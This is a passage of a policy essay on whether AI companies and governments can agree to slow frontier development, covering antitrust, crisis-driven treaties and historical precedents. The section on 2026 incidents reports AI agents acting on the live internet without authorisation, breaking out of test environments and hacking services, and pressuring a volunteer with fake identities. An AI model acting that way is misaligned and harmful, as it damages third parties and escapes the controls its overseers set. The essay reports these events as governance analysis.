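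The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives may support the same policy without having agreed to do so, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A private deal would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 1978 the Court ruled on a case in which engineers had refused to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that they could not defend the rule by saying that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would want to make a similar defence.

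Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies talk about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results and accident reports, but it would only weakly protect a joint limit on training, because private customers could still sue. A company has a much stronger defence if a statute requires it to limit its training, so competition law gives companies that want a slowdown another reason to ask for binding rules.

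## Would a crisis make binding rules possible?

Companies that want to slow down need governments to require it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this is most likely to change after a crisis, because governments may accept binding rules on frontier AI only when doing nothing is worse for them than coordinating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that would do it 200 units of harm. A treaty that removed the danger would prevent 2 units of harm a year on average. If the treaty also did 5 units of harm a year through lost growth and exposed secrets, the government wouldn't sign. If an accident then raised its estimate of the yearly chance of disaster to 5%, the treaty would prevent 10 units of harm a year, and the government would sign. But the same accident could show how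 powerful AI had become. If the government decided that keeping up with its rivals was worth 15 units a year, it would race harder than before.

### From shock to treaty

According to Chatham House, a crisis leads to new rules only if people see it as a danger to everyone rather than one company's or country's mistake. Power then becomes temporarily concentrated among a few officials and experts, who can get past the people who normally block decisions. They work mostly through existing laws and organisations, because a crisis can speed up the work of existing institutions but rarely creates new ones. The new rules last only if enough powerful governments and companies still gain from them once the fear has passed.

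Wilkinson and colleagues think a disaster is most likely to lead to binding rules if it causes undeniable harm and hits all the major powers about equally. It also helps if people trust the experts in the field and some organisation already coordinates responses. An AI failure that froze payments in New York, Shanghai and Frankfurt on the same day would fit, but a laboratory accident that hurt only Americans would affect the major powers too unequally.

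They want governments to draft treaties now, in modules, so that negotiators can pick the ones that fit whatever has gone wrong. The drafts would include "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would set off agreed steps. National AI institutes would get a formal role in emergencies. Governments would give themselves temporary powers to demand data or restrict an AI system. The triggers for these powers would be fixed in advance, and courts could review how the powers were used. Developers would build in ways to shut their models down. Countries would also prepare to investigate incidents together, so that they could agree on the cause.

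Wilkinson and colleagues want states to draft treaties before a crisis, settling the main obligations and leaving the hardest questions, about enforcement and sovereignty, until the treaties take effect. But the United States and China would hardly need a crisis to reach agreement if they could settle the main obligations now. If they can't, other countries or researchers will have to write the drafts, and the two powers may ignore them.

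Leicht expects less from a crisis. He thinks governments will make many small agreements, each in reaction to a particular event, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or an arms race becoming too expensive for the countries leading it. Heads of government would settle the terms in late-night meetings with hastily assembled advisers. Leicht therefore wants short texts that leaders can adopt in part, written in the language of the ministries that would apply them. Since nobody knows which event will come, he would rather have many rough drafts than one polished treaty. Narrow texts are easier to sign, but each leaves most of the dangers unaddressed. A pact against AI-designed pathogens, for example, would not stop a company from losing control of a model.

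### What earlier crises produced

Leicht, like Wilkinson and colleagues, argues from historical examples. The table compares four that ended in an agreement and two that produced much less.

| Crisis | What was ready | What states agreed | Legal force | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the naval race after the First World War | A detailed American plan | Limits on battleships and aircraft carriers, 1922 | Treaty | Until the end of 1936 |
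| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help | Two conventions in 1986 and a third in 1994 | Treaties without penalties | Still in force |
| Banking crisis, 2007–08 | An international committee of bank regulators and its earlier rules | Basel III, 2010 | None, until countries put it into national law | Mostly still applied |
| Iran's growing nuclear programme | An interim deal from 2013, with inspectors already in Iran | Limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, 2015 | Political commitment, with some parts in a binding Security Council resolution | The United States left in 2018 |
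| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Non-binding UN norms from 2015 | No new agreement | None | – |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization and its binding health regulations | Amended regulations in 2024, a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 | Binding only on states that accept them | The amendments took effect in 2025; the United States rejected them |

The First World War, the disaster behind the Washington Naval Treaty, ended in 1918, but the naval race went on for three more years. Leicht attributes the treaty to the cost of continuing that race. The Americans had also prepared well. On the first day of the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes named the ships that each navy should scrap. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes learned how small a fleet Japan would accept. The limits needed no inspectors because battleships are hard to hide. However,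 the treaty did not restrict the number of cruisers, and the navies began competing in those instead. The AI race could also become too expensive. If investors stopped paying for larger models, the United States and China would have less to lose by agreeing not to build them.

After Chernobyl, governments acted much faster. Experts drafted two conventions in four weeks that summer, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The IAEA's members adopted both in September 1986, five months after the explosion, and the reporting convention took effect in October. The experts could work from guidelines that the agency had published in 1984 and 1985. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had prompted those guidelines, but it had not alarmed governments enough to make them binding.

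The reporting convention is binding, but it gives states considerable discretion. A government must immediately notify any country that an accident may affect, but it decides for itself whether the radiation could matter to that country. It can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and it can opt out of the procedure for taking disputes to court. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no government reported one.

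The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires countries with nuclear power plants to have safety laws and a regulator. They report to each other every three years, but the convention sets no penalty for poor safety. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment on upgrading older reactors. The members already had a convention and an experienced agency to build on, but the United States and others objected, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The response to Chernobyl is therefore a good precedent for a duty to report AI accidents, but a weak one for a cap on AI training.

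Chatham House considers the response to the banking crisis a success because the crisis hurt all the major economies, had causes that experts understood, and gave power to existing institutions. The resulting Basel III rules raised the core capital that banks must hold against losses, from 2% of their risk-weighted assets to 7% in normal times. But the rules are not a treaty, and the committee that wrote them has no legal authority over its members. It does publish reports on whether members follow its rules, and in 2014 it found part of the EU's version "materially non-compliant".

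Most of the Basel rules have lasted, which shows that an international standard can work without being binding. National regulators had their own reasons to apply the rules, and already had the staff and legal powers to do so. Few governments have AI regulators with similar staff and powers. Governments did relax some of the Basel rules as memories of the crisis faded. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized American banks from the strictest supervision, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

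Leicht thinks the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China and Russia supported, may be the best model for an AI agreement. No disaster had occurred, but Iran was getting closer to being able to build a bomb, and sanctions were hurting its economy. The Obama administration told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor a signed document. This status allowed the administration to avoid a Senate vote, but also made it easier for Trump to leave in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. Like most nuclear inspections, the deal restrained a weaker country and not the leading powers.

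WannaCry, a malicious program that locked users out of their files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It badly disrupted British hospitals, and Chatham House puts the global cost at around $8 billion. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but UN talks on rules for states in cyberspace collapsed a month after the attack. The program spread through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own use before hackers leaked it. Governments that want to use such flaws have a reason to avoid strict rules about them, and they may also want to avoid strict rules about AI models that are good at hacking.

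COVID-19 is harder to fit into the theory. It killed people in every major country, medicine is a field with recognised experts, and the World Health Organization already existed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor result to disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the organisation's weakness. They may be right, but they worked out their conditions after seeing how these crises ended, and they could probably also find a missing condition if a future AI disaster produced no treaty.

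Of the agreements in the table, only the naval treaty put a binding limit on something the great powers were racing to build, and they agreed to it because of the cost of the race rather than a disaster. Six cases are too few to show what usually happens, but they give little support to the idea that an AI disaster would lead to a cap on frontier training.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change any government's position?

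In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

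The same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and later paused nearly all work with its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October.

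The American government did not change course. Trump agreed with Xi that week to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said others wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead of China. The two governments also promised to set up their channel for AI incidents. The summer's events may have encouraged them, but they had been moving towards talks on AI since the spring, so the timing alone does not show that the incidents led to the promise.

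Some members of Congress did react, and by August they were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

Britain's position changed more, but slowly. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the incidents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He listed £115 million for two programmes, one of them to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but did not announce an AI bill. In a letter on 23 September, he said only that he was keeping all options under consideration.

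Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November, when he proposed the Manchester Compact, that the world was at a tipping point (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he explains what had changed. He cites a letter he had just received from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). In it, they warn that companies are using AI to build their next models and that control might not keep up. Burnham says people at the leading laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene. He also says Britain's cybersecurity agency had heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

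These reasons suggest that expert advice and a growing number of attacks moved Burnham more than the summer's incidents did. The July test may still have influenced him indirectly, since the institute that ran it also wrote the letter. Britain had changed prime minister during the year, so Burnham's own judgement may explain some of the difference.

The incidents do not refute the Chatham House argument, because they did far less harm than the crises it describes and were closer to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl. But they show that a warning without many victims was not enough to move the government with the most power over frontier developers.

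### Could a crisis make agreement harder?

A disaster that shows what AI can do may make governments want more of it. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed every government the power of the atomic bomb, and two weeks later Stalin created a special committee to build one. The next year the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. An AI system that shut down a country's electricity grid might likewise impress generals as a weapon at least as much as it frightened them.

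Governments may also disagree about what happened. The United States and Britain took seven months to formally blame North Korea for WannaCry. An AI incident could be harder to explain, even with good evidence. AISI had records of its own test, but in its first report it could not establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a simulation. Investigators from a rival country would have less information and more reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Joint investigations would help only if companies and governments shared records they normally keep secret.

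Rules written in haste or anger can be bad ones. Leicht cites the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored expert advice because voters wanted to punish Germany. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy.

Drafts prepared in advance would reduce this danger, but AI companies can prepare too. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They reportedly believe no regulation can pass now, and are briefing members of Congress to influence the rules that would follow a catastrophe. If governments and independent researchers have no drafts of their own, the companies' proposals may be the only detailed ones available.

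The most serious objection to waiting for a grave disaster is that people might not recover from the first one. If there were a one-in-five chance that the first disaster would be unrecoverable, waiting would fail at least a fifth of the time, however good the draft agreements were. Some lesser harms are also irreversible, such as the theft and publication of the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen.

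Smaller accidents do not always lead governments to act, even if they usually come first and leave time to do so. The small accidents of 2026 did not persuade Washington, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A duty to report incidents would at least reveal more such warnings.

Leicht's defence is that governments will not agree to broad preventive rules, so preparing for a crisis is the best use of limited effort. Even if that is right about the politics, it doesn't make waiting safe. Anyone who thinks the world might not recover from the first grave disaster has good reason to keep trying for an agreement beforehand, even if the chance of success is small.

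### Why negotiate before a crisis?

Drafting and negotiating early can lead to a binding agreement on an international danger even without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues' example of a draft kept ready is a US-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Supporters had the text for years before governments adopted a version in 2016, after political support changed gradually, without a sudden crisis.

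The earlier ozone negotiations also show how a weak agreement can make a stronger one easier to reach. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that required them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Negotiators already had a treaty to build on, and they added binding cuts in September 1987. A convention on AI that began with sharing research and reporting accidents could grow in the same way, although CFCs mattered far less to rival powers than AI does.

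A closer precedent for rivals is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis followed two months later. In July 1963, the three governments agreed on the treaty in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow.

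The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that the United States and the Soviet Union could detect from outside each other's territory. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need; the Americans had asked for seven a year and the Soviets had offered three. A similar AI agreement might cover training in the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and leave smaller sites for later. But such gaps can last a long time. Both countries went on testing bombs underground for almost thirty years after the treaty.
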